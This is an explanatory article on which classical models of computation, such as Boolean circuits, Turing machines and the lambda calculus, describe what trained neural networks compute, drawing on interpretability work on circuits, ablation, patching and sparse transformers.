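# Which models of computation describe what trained neural networks compute

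## What a model of computation is, and three questions to ask of a network

A model of computation is a set of basic operations together with rules for combining them. Boolean circuits combine logic gates, Turing machines combine small steps of reading and writing on a tape, and the lambda calculus combines functions by substituting one into another. A programmer writing ordinary software chooses a model in advance, usually by choosing a programming language. A neural network is instead produced by a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and no person specifies the steps from input to output. Researchers disagree about which terms to use to describe what the trained network computes. In the lecture slides *Neural computation models*, Hsu (2025) asks whether a neural network simulates a more classical type of machine and, if so, how it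 simulates that machine's components. Much of the work on this question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

### The parts of a network, and two ways to interfere with them

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and several layers in sequence make a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Training fixes the weights and biases, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, depend on the input.

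Most language models are transformers. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the architecture in about 50 lines. A transformer receives text as tokens, typically fragments of words. It assigns each token a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Attention then moves information between positions. One matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and two more turn every vector in the context into a key and a value. The inner product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, is the score for that key's token. A softmax (raise e to each score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. An attention head is one copy of this procedure with its own matrices. Each layer runs several heads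 in parallel, and then an MLP processes each position separately.

Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. This vector is the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare it to an addressable memory, since each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of it. On the usual account, the stream holds features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word's part of speech, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Features and the weights between them form a graph, and an interpretability circuit is a part of that graph that researchers think carries out some task. Despite the shared name, it need not resemble a Boolean circuit.

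Researchers test such claims by interfering with the network. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and measures how the output changes. The result can be hard to interpret because one neuron often helps represent several features, and disabling it disturbs all of them. Activation patching is more selective, and Millière and Buckner explain it with a prompt about capitals. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and it outputs "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the France prompt. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information about the country that the model uses to produce its answer. Repeating the swap for many components shows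 which ones matter.

### Three classical models

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* is one of many recent works to borrow the standard definition of a Boolean circuit.

In that 2025 paper, as in the textbooks, a circuit is a directed graph without loops. Its source nodes hold the input bits, every other node is a gate that applies a logical operation such as AND, OR or NOT, and one final node holds the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of input nodes, so a circuit for four bits cannot accept a fifth. Handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one per length, and the circuits in a family need not have anything in common unless a further condition is added.

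A Turing machine has no such limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, an unbounded tape of squares that each hold one symbol, and a table of transition rules. At each step the machine scans one square. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The same finite table works for inputs of any length.

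Everything in the lambda calculus is a function, and there is no tape or gates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi* lists three ways to form a term: a variable x is a term, applying a term M to a term N gives the term (MN), and λx.M is the function that takes x and returns M. Computation consists of applying one rewriting rule, beta-reduction, which turns (λx.M)N into M with N in place of x. Truth values are functions too. True is λxy.x, which takes two arguments and returns the first, and false is λxy.y, which returns the second.

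Turing machines and the lambda calculus are very different, but they compute exactly the same functions, as do most programming languages. According to the Church-Turing thesis, these are all the functions that any effective procedure can compute. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, call the thesis extensional, meaning that it concerns what can be computed, and contrast it with intensional questions about how a computation proceeds. White (2014), in *Pluralism Ignored*, argues that philosophers of computation have neglected this difference, and that many delicate questions about minds and programs depend on the finer, intensional kind of equivalence. The difference matters for networks too, because knowing that some Turing machine could reproduce a network's outputs doesn't tell us which steps the network takes.

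### Four-bit parity in several models

Parity illustrates the difference. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Four bits x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ have 16 possible inputs. In the table below, s is the number of ones, ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ, and E and O are the states "even" and "odd" of a machine described later.

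| Input | s | x₁⊕x₂ | x₃⊕x₄ | State after each bit | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | E E E E | 0 |
| 0001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | E E E O | 1 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | E E O O | 1 |
| 0011 | 2 | 0 | 0 | E E O E | 0 |
| 0100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | E O O O | 1 |
| 0101 | 2 | 1 | 1 | E O O E | 0 |
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 1 | E O E E | 0 |
| 0111 | 3 | 1 | 0 | E O E O | 1 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | O O O O | 1 |
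| 1001 | 2 | 1 | 1 | O O O E | 0 |
| 1010 | 2 | 1 | 1 | O O E E | 0 |
| 1011 | 3 | 1 | 0 | O O E O | 1 |
| 1100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | O E E E | 0 |
| 1101 | 3 | 0 | 1 | O E E O | 1 |
| 1110 | 3 | 0 | 1 | O E O O | 1 |
| 1111 | 4 | 0 | 0 | O E O E | 0 |

You can compute parity using only the first and last columns, by finding the input's row and reading off the answer. A table like this works for any function of four bits, but its length doubles with every extra bit.

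A Boolean circuit needs three XOR gates to compute the parity of four bits. One gate combines x₁ with x₂, another combines x₃ with x₄, and the last combines their outputs. On the input 1011, the first pair gives 1, the second pair gives 0, and the final gate outputs 1.

The two-state machine starts in the state "even" and reads one bit at a time from left to right. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 flips it. When the machine reaches the blank square after the input, it writes 0 if the state is "even" and 1 if it is "odd". On 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd. It never computes x₃⊕x₄. The same rules would work on a string of a million bits.

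For the lambda calculus, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the term xor = λpq.p(q false true)q. Four-bit parity is then λabcd.xor (xor a b)(xor c d). Applied to true, false, true, true, which corresponds to 1011, this becomes xor P Q, where P is (xor true false) and Q is (xor true true). Reducing the outermost xor gives P (Q false true) Q. The unreduced term Q now appears twice, which has no counterpart in the circuit. P reduces to true, which selects the first of its two arguments, (Q false true). Q then reduces to false, which selects the second of its arguments, so the answer is true. Reducing the inner terms first would give the same answer.

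The ReLU network starts from the sum s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and outputs

s − 2ReLU(s−1) + 2ReLU(s−2) − 2ReLU(s−3).

Since s is never negative, the first term is itself the output of a neuron, ReLU(s), so four hidden neurons suffice. The graph of the formula is a zigzag, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and repeats:

| s | −2ReLU(s−1) | 2ReLU(s−2) | −2ReLU(s−3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
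| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

*Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) contains the general version, which handles k bits using at most k + 1 ReLUs with bends at the whole numbers from 0 to k.

All these devices compute the same function, but their steps differ. An XOR gate reads two bits and a Turing machine scans one square at a time, however long the input, but every hidden neuron in the network reads every input. For a thousand-bit input, each hidden neuron would have a thousand incoming weights, and replacing it with small gates would require a whole circuit for addition.

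The choice of ReLU neurons does not determine the mechanism either, meaning the steps by which a system gets from input to output. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes a narrower and deeper network, with at most two neurons in any layer. It divides s, the number of 1s in the input, by 4, then twice applies a triangle-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 between 0 and ½ and falls back to 0 between ½ and 1. The values 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 become 0, ½, 1, ½, 0 after the first application and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 after the second. Each application folds the number line, and after the first fold the network no longer distinguishes an input with one 1 from an input with three.

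### Could compute, does compute, and how

Discussions of what networks compute often conflate three questions: what an architecture could compute with suitable weights, which function a particular trained network computes, and how it computes that function.

Researchers can answer questions about architectures by proving theorems. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every input length and that two layers are enough. Their proof of the one-layer limit uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the output when flipped, averaged over all inputs. Parity on n bits has average sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the output, whereas the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. The known two-layer constructions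 rely on impractical features, such as position vectors that depend on the input's total length. The paper also gives a four-layer construction that avoids these features.

Whether a transformer can compute parity depends on whether one network must handle every input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues require this. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) allows a different network for each length, so its result doesn't contradict theirs. It simulates the parity machine with a single transformer layer, in which attention computes running sums in parallel and the MLP reduces them to even or odd.

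Even if the answer is yes, training may not find the right weights. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) therefore separates expressivity from trainability. Parity is a good example of the difference. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and modest weights can express parity, before studying how hard parity is to learn.

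To find out which function a trained network computes, one has to examine the network. A researcher can check all 16 possible four-bit inputs, but realistic inputs are too numerous to check, and a network that matches the intended function on a sample may differ from it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to simulate many different automata, and the networks succeeded on inputs like those in training but did poorly on unseen lengths. Such a network computes a function that matches the intended one on only some inputs. Theory can sometimes predict when the two will differ. In the experiments of *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), trained transformers kept 100% accuracy across lengths on every formal language within their predicted expressive power, and consistently made errors on the languages outside it.

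Knowing the function does not reveal the mechanism either. Millière and Buckner make this point about language models, where high test scores may come from memorised patterns or from something closer to the ability the test was meant to measure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms as transformers for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order; two count, using the fact that a list with a duplicate must also lack some number. From each algorithm they generated 100 networks with different weights and architectures. All 600 were more than 96% accurate, so the algorithms could not be told apart by accuracy, but they could be by internal activations. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01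 between the sorting and counting groups.

The middling 0.43 also raises a difficulty, because whether four ways of sorting count as one mechanism or four depends on how much detail one wants to keep. Sun and Toneva therefore treat an interpretation as relative to a chosen level of abstraction. A trained network also may not use the neatest mechanism available. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives a four-neuron ReLU network that computes three-bit parity, but the networks trained for that study did not learn this solution.

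### What to want from a description

A description of a network should be both accurate and short. Accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since the full list of weights is perfectly accurate. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write any language model as a single enormous composite function, but that this would explain nothing about its behaviour. "It computes parity" is a short and accurate description of the four-bit ReLU network, but we can't use it to predict what happens when someone interferes with the network's parts.

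The formula with bends at 1, 2 and 3 correctly predicts what happens when we intervene on the network, and the three-gate circuit does not. Ablating the neuron ReLU(s−3) changes the output on only one of the sixteen rows, 1111, where it becomes 2. In the circuit, holding any one gate at 0 makes the output wrong on eight rows. Patching also distinguishes the two descriptions. The inputs 0000 and 1100 both give x₁⊕x₂ = 0, so copying that gate's value from one run to the other has no effect. But copying the value of ReLU(s−1) from a run on 1100 into a run on 0000 changes the network's output from 0 to −2. Describing this network as three XOR gates therefore gives the right output for every input but the wrong results for these experiments, which is why formal tests of a description compare interventions as well as outputs.

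It should also hold for inputs that nobody used to derive it. Suppose an engineer connects a fifth input to the same sum, with the same weight as the others. The two-state machine would still give the correct parity, but for five ones the ReLU formula gives 5 − 8 + 6 − 4 = −1 instead of 1. A researcher who had found the three bends would have expected this, unlike one who had concluded from the sixteen rows that the network computes parity.

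## Networks as circuits

Researchers most often describe the inside of a trained network in terms of circuits. In interpretability research, the usual sense of the word goes back to Chris Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. They found that a neuron that responds to cars gets its input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) summarise Olah's notion of a circuit as overlapping units that compute features from other features and that one could, in theory, understand from the weights. This sense differs from the Boolean circuits of complexity theory, which studies how many resources a computation needs.

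An interpretability circuit is a part of a network, and the values passing through it are real numbers. The car neuron, for example, can fire weakly or strongly. A Boolean circuit is a complete device that computes a function from 0s and 1s. Finding interpretability circuits in a network therefore doesn't show that the whole network is best described as a Boolean circuit.

### Extracting a circuit

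Shi and colleagues give GPT-2 small, an early language model, prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Any two digits above 73 would be a sensible continuation. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher first chooses the nodes. Shi and colleagues use whole attention heads and MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single neurons and counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Large nodes keep the graph manageable, but each may perform several functions.

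Each head or MLP can in principle read what all the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, so the full graph has an edge from every component to every later one. The researcher keeps a subset of these edges that connects the input to the output. Some methods delete edges one at a time and measure the effect. Others use gradients to estimate how much each node matters and keep the highest-scoring nodes.

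The researcher then ablates everything else. Components that stay in the circuit still need a value along each deleted edge. This can be zero, the average over many texts, or the value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. The choice affects the result. For example, a corrupted prompt preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so a component that handles the shared part will look irrelevant even if the model needs it.

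Finally the researcher measures how much of the behaviour survives. Let m be the score for the task, for example how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the score with every node ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty one 0 and the circuit 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They define completeness by the same formula, with the circuit ablated and the rest left running, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and, a little confusingly, completeness 0.

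Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement. This is strong evidence that small parts of a large model can control a narrow behaviour. However, the experiment didn't test removing attention heads, which all kept running, so the 200 neurons don't fully explain how the model matches verbs to subjects.

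### The case for Boolean circuits

One argument for the Boolean model starts from numerical precision. Networks run on digital hardware, so every number in them has finitely many bits. Engineers often reduce the number of bits further, sometimes down to integers, and performance stays similar. If fine analogue detail mattered to what the network computes, rounding should do more harm. Training does need smooth quantities, because gradient descent uses the rate at which the error changes with each weight. On this view, analogue quantities are needed only for training, and the trained network is a Boolean circuit.

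Any program on a digital computer is a Boolean circuit at the level of the chip, so it is trivially true that a trained network is one. The stronger claim is that the network's own variables are on or off. Rounding doesn't establish this, because an eight-bit number still has 256 levels and can serve as a magnitude. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small networks trained to write Python. They extracted circuits for simple tasks and forced every node to take one of only two values. Many of the circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Some nodes did not fit two values. One took three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others grew steadily through the text, so that attention would favour recent tokens. A Boolean circuit can encode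 such a quantity on several wires, each carrying one binary digit, but the network has no separate part for each digit.

Turing machines, Boolean circuits and the lambda calculus all produce complicated behaviour by composing pieces that each read only a small amount of information. This limit is essential because a piece that could read everything could be a lookup table. The principle alone leads to Boolean circuits when applied to functions of bits. If this kind of composition is what all these models of computation have in common, then looking for it in a trained network is a reasonable way to look for an algorithm. The car neuron, built from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, is the kind of structure one would hope to find.

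*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the argument some mathematical support. A Turing machine that runs for T steps on inputs of a given length can be turned into a circuit with one layer of gates for each step, where wires carry the contents of the tape and the machine's state from one layer to the next. Each gate needs at most three inputs because the machine's rule is local, and a careful version of the construction uses on the order of T log T gates. A small group of neurons can imitate each gate. So for every function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, and for each input length and precision, there is a reasonably sized network that computes it using parts with only a few inputs each.

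Training may still find a quite different network for the same function, as it did for three-bit parity.

### Wide neurons, lookup tables and loops

Neurons in trained networks take many more than two or three inputs. Each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, takes a vector of 4,096 numbers. Poggio's paper addresses this difference, at least for threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some threshold. A circuit of two-input gates can add up the terms and compare the total with the threshold, and its size grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs.

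A trained network can therefore be translated into a circuit of logic gates, but the circuit is a poor description of what the network computes. Suppose the weights and activations have eight bits each, so that each product has sixteen. A neuron that adds 4,096 products needs 4,095 additions. Each addition takes at least sixteen one-bit adders of about five gates each, so the neuron needs more than 300,000 gates, not counting those for multiplication. Almost all of these gates handle carries and partial sums. The order of the additions is arbitrary, and a different order gives different partial sums. We couldn't determine which order is right by any experiment on the neuron's inputs and output, so the circuit adds a great deal of detail that nobody can test.

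Another problem is that a family of circuits can use an unrelated circuit for each input length, which complexity theorists call non-uniformity. A non-uniform model can "solve" the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. There are 1,024 ten-bit programs. Each one either stops or doesn't, so a table of the 1,024 correct answers exists, and so does a circuit that contains the table. The same is true of every other length, but we have no procedure for writing the circuits down.

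Limiting circuit size excludes large lookup tables, but not circuit families that solve undecidable problems. For parity on 30 bits, a table needs about a billion entries, while a chain of XOR gates needs 29 gates. But small circuits can also solve a version of the halting problem in which an input of n ones represents the question of whether the nth program stops. Each length has only one such question, so a circuit that always outputs the same bit can answer it. To exclude such families, theorists require uniformity, meaning that one efficient algorithm must generate the whole family. Poggio's unrolled Turing machines satisfy this requirement.

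A transformer resembles a uniform circuit family more than an arbitrary one, since it applies the same weights at every position and to every input length up to its maximum. A circuit diagram drawn for a 20-token prompt doesn't show that the weights are shared. It shows 20 copies of a neuron as 20 nodes, and it doesn't show what would happen at token 21. A researcher who wants to claim that the network has a general method therefore has to test other lengths.

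Circuits also have no loops. This is not a problem for describing a single pass through a transformer, which has none either. When the model writes text, however, each token it produces becomes part of the next input. A circuit containing a copy of the network for every token would still make correct predictions, but it cannot concisely express "repeat this step until the list is finished".

### What theorists can prove about circuits

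Some sceptics of interpretability argue that circuits in general are too hard to understand, and cite the record of complexity theory as evidence. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove lower bounds, which are theorems that a particular function needs at least a certain number of gates. Almost every function needs exponentially many, but the bounds proved for functions that someone can actually specify are tiny.

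Work in 2026 has slightly improved the known lower bounds on circuit size. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), Mishra and Santhanam raised the best bound for circuits of arbitrary two-input gates from about 3.1n to about 3.5n, where n is the number of input bits. The same paper describes a larger advance by OpenAI on circuits with only three layers of gates, in which each gate may read any number of inputs. It found an explicit function for which the size of such circuits must grow faster than 2^√n, passing a barrier that had stood for about forty years. For the result to carry over to ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth, the exponent would have to grow faster than n/log log n, which is much larger than √n. For 3-SAT, the standard example of a problem that seems to need exponential time, *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for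 Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a lower bound of less than two and a half gates per input bit. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that any specific function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs even 10n gates.

So the sceptics' premise still holds after the new results, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. A lower bound applies to every possible circuit for a function, including those nobody has thought of, whereas an interpretability researcher has one particular network and can run it, patch it and take it apart. Because the known bounds are weak, nobody can argue that a network must be using a familiar algorithm on the grounds that the task is too hard for anything smaller.

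### How hard it is to find the right circuit

Finding a circuit can be hard even with full access to the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) consider the problem of deciding, for a given MLP, input and maximum size, whether some set of neurons within that size gives the network's output on that input when all the other neurons are removed. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

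If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem moves to a higher complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching for an input on which it fails. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Versions that use patching instead of deletion are also hard.

Adolfi and colleagues also find that it is easier to search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it. One can be found by deleting neurons one after another until the output changes, then putting the last one back. That neuron is necessary, but many of the others may be useless, since the procedure doesn't check them. A widely used discovery algorithm, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, works similarly, removing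 a component whenever the effect on behaviour is small. Adolfi and colleagues say this explains why such methods find interesting circuits that are too large or that fail on new inputs.

These are worst-case theorems about MLPs, though transformers contain MLPs. A trained network might have some regular structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. The local problem is NP-complete, so one can translate it into a logical satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice.

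### Testing published circuits

Shi and colleagues examined six circuits that other researchers had described. Two came from transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a program, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes a sentence about a war that began in 1973 with a later end year.

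They derived three strict tests from the idea of a perfect circuit. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still depend statistically on the original model's scores. The minimality test adds a random, presumably useless path to the circuit and checks whether deleting each real edge has a larger effect than deleting an edge from that path.

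| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, and the two circuits that fail every test come from GPT-2 small, so the results get worse as the networks get more realistic. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of the edges of the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

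The circuits are still far from arbitrary. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits. The two from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model's edges. The failures also don't prove that no good circuit exists for these tasks, since the tests concern the particular circuits that people had found by hand.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

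Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a network has only a few input and output connections, so the objection about wide neurons does not apply.

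The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and for each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

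Their circuit for closing a Python string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A string can open with a single or double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the current position, and the model predicts the matching mark.

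Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the circuit let the researchers predict an error that they had no other reason to expect.

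Small, readable circuits can also mislead. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main result on models trained on simple stories. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" if it mentions a male name and "when" if it mentions a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

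In another of Drori's experiments, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". During pruning the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong. Adolfi and colleagues describe this gap between explaining a network on some inputs and on all inputs, and here it appears in a network built to be readable. Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then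 have had around 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without pruning the model for a task. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most a quarter, and the rule held up on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model passed, as did about 10% in a sparse model of Drori's. In the dense version of Drori's model 1.5% passed,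 and in another dense model 0.4%. Sparse training makes single weights easier to explain, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description.

A network can also be sparse in its activity. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a model trained on children's stories. At most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of its MLPs can be active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts examined beyond the main example, fewer than 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, with a median of 12. These circuits have few neurons, but each circuit explains only a single prediction, and every neuron still takes all 256 numbers in the residual stream as input. Sparse activity is therefore enough to give a short list of causes for a prediction, but the few-input argument also requires few connections.

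Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. With the total number of weights held fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. However, they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this as an open problem. If a dense network can do the same work with so much less computation, it is probably not a few-input circuit with some extra weights attached. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network packs many sparse computations into the same neurons.

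There is some evidence that sparse and dense networks nevertheless share mechanisms. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

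## Turing machines and the lambda calculus

Turing machines can loop, unlike circuits. A machine applies one finite table of rules repeatedly until it halts, however long that takes. A recurrent network can loop too, because it feeds its activations back into itself at each time step. But it has a fixed number of neurons, while a Turing machine's tape has no fixed length. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that for every Turing machine there is a recurrent network of fixed size that simulates it by storing the tape in the digits of its activations.

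### Keeping a tape in two numbers

Their neurons apply a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative numbers into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The simulation first replaces the Turing machine's tape with two stacks, which are piles of symbols where only the top one is accessible. The first stack holds everything to the left of the machine's head, and the second holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right. To move right, the machine pops a symbol off the second stack and pushes it onto the first.

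Each stack of bits is then a single number q, written in base 4 with the top of the stack as its first digit. The digit 1 represents the bit 0, the digit 3 represents the bit 1, and an empty stack is 0. Pushing a bit b changes q to q/4 + (2b+1)/4, which shifts the old digits one place to the right and puts the new one in front. Popping b changes q to 4q − (2b+1). Here is what happens when the network pushes 1, 1 and 0, then pops them all:

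| Operation | q | q in base 4 | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 = 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Push 1 | 3/16 + 3/4 = 15/16 | 0.33 | 1, 1 |
| Push 0 | 15/64 + 1/4 = 31/64 | 0.133 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Pop 0 | 31/16 − 1 = 15/16 | 0.33 | 1, 1 |
| Pop 1 | 15/4 − 3 = 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Pop 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 | empty |

One neuron can read the top bit by computing σ(4q − 2). For q = 31/64 this gives σ(−1/16) = 0, and for q = 15/16 it gives σ(7/4) = 1. Another neuron computes σ(4q), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

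Bournez, Cohen and Wurm explain in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* why the choice of digits matters. In ordinary binary, a number just below ½ begins with 0 and a number just above it begins with 1. A network reading the first bit would need an output that jumps at ½, but networks of this kind compute only continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top lies between ¼ and ½, and a stack with 1 on top lies between ¾ and 1. No stack lies between ½ and ¾, so the output can rise gradually there.

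The machine's table of rules is finite, so neurons acting as logic gates can handle it. The rules decide whether to pop a stack or leave it alone, which seems to require multiplying q by a control signal, and these neurons can only add. Siegelmann and Sontag use large negative numbers instead. If c is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave alone", the new value is

σ(4q − 2b − 4 + 3c) + σ(q − c).

When c = 0, the input to σ in the first term is negative, so that term is 0 and q remains. When c = 1, the second term is 0 and the first is 4q − 2b − 1, the popped stack. The simulation takes about four network updates per machine step. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of any other machine and runs it.

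### How many digits fit

The construction needs exact arithmetic. If the stored number is q + ε instead of q, a pop gives 4(q + ε) − (2b+1), which is the right answer plus 4ε. After k pops the error is 4ᵏε.

A single-precision floating-point number stores its digits in a 24-bit significand. Each stack symbol is a base-4 digit, which takes two bits, so the number holds about 12 symbols. A thirteenth push rounds off the symbol at the bottom. If that symbol was a 0, the stack will look empty one step too early. If it was a 1, rounding up eventually leaves q at exactly 1, and since 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, the stack never empties.

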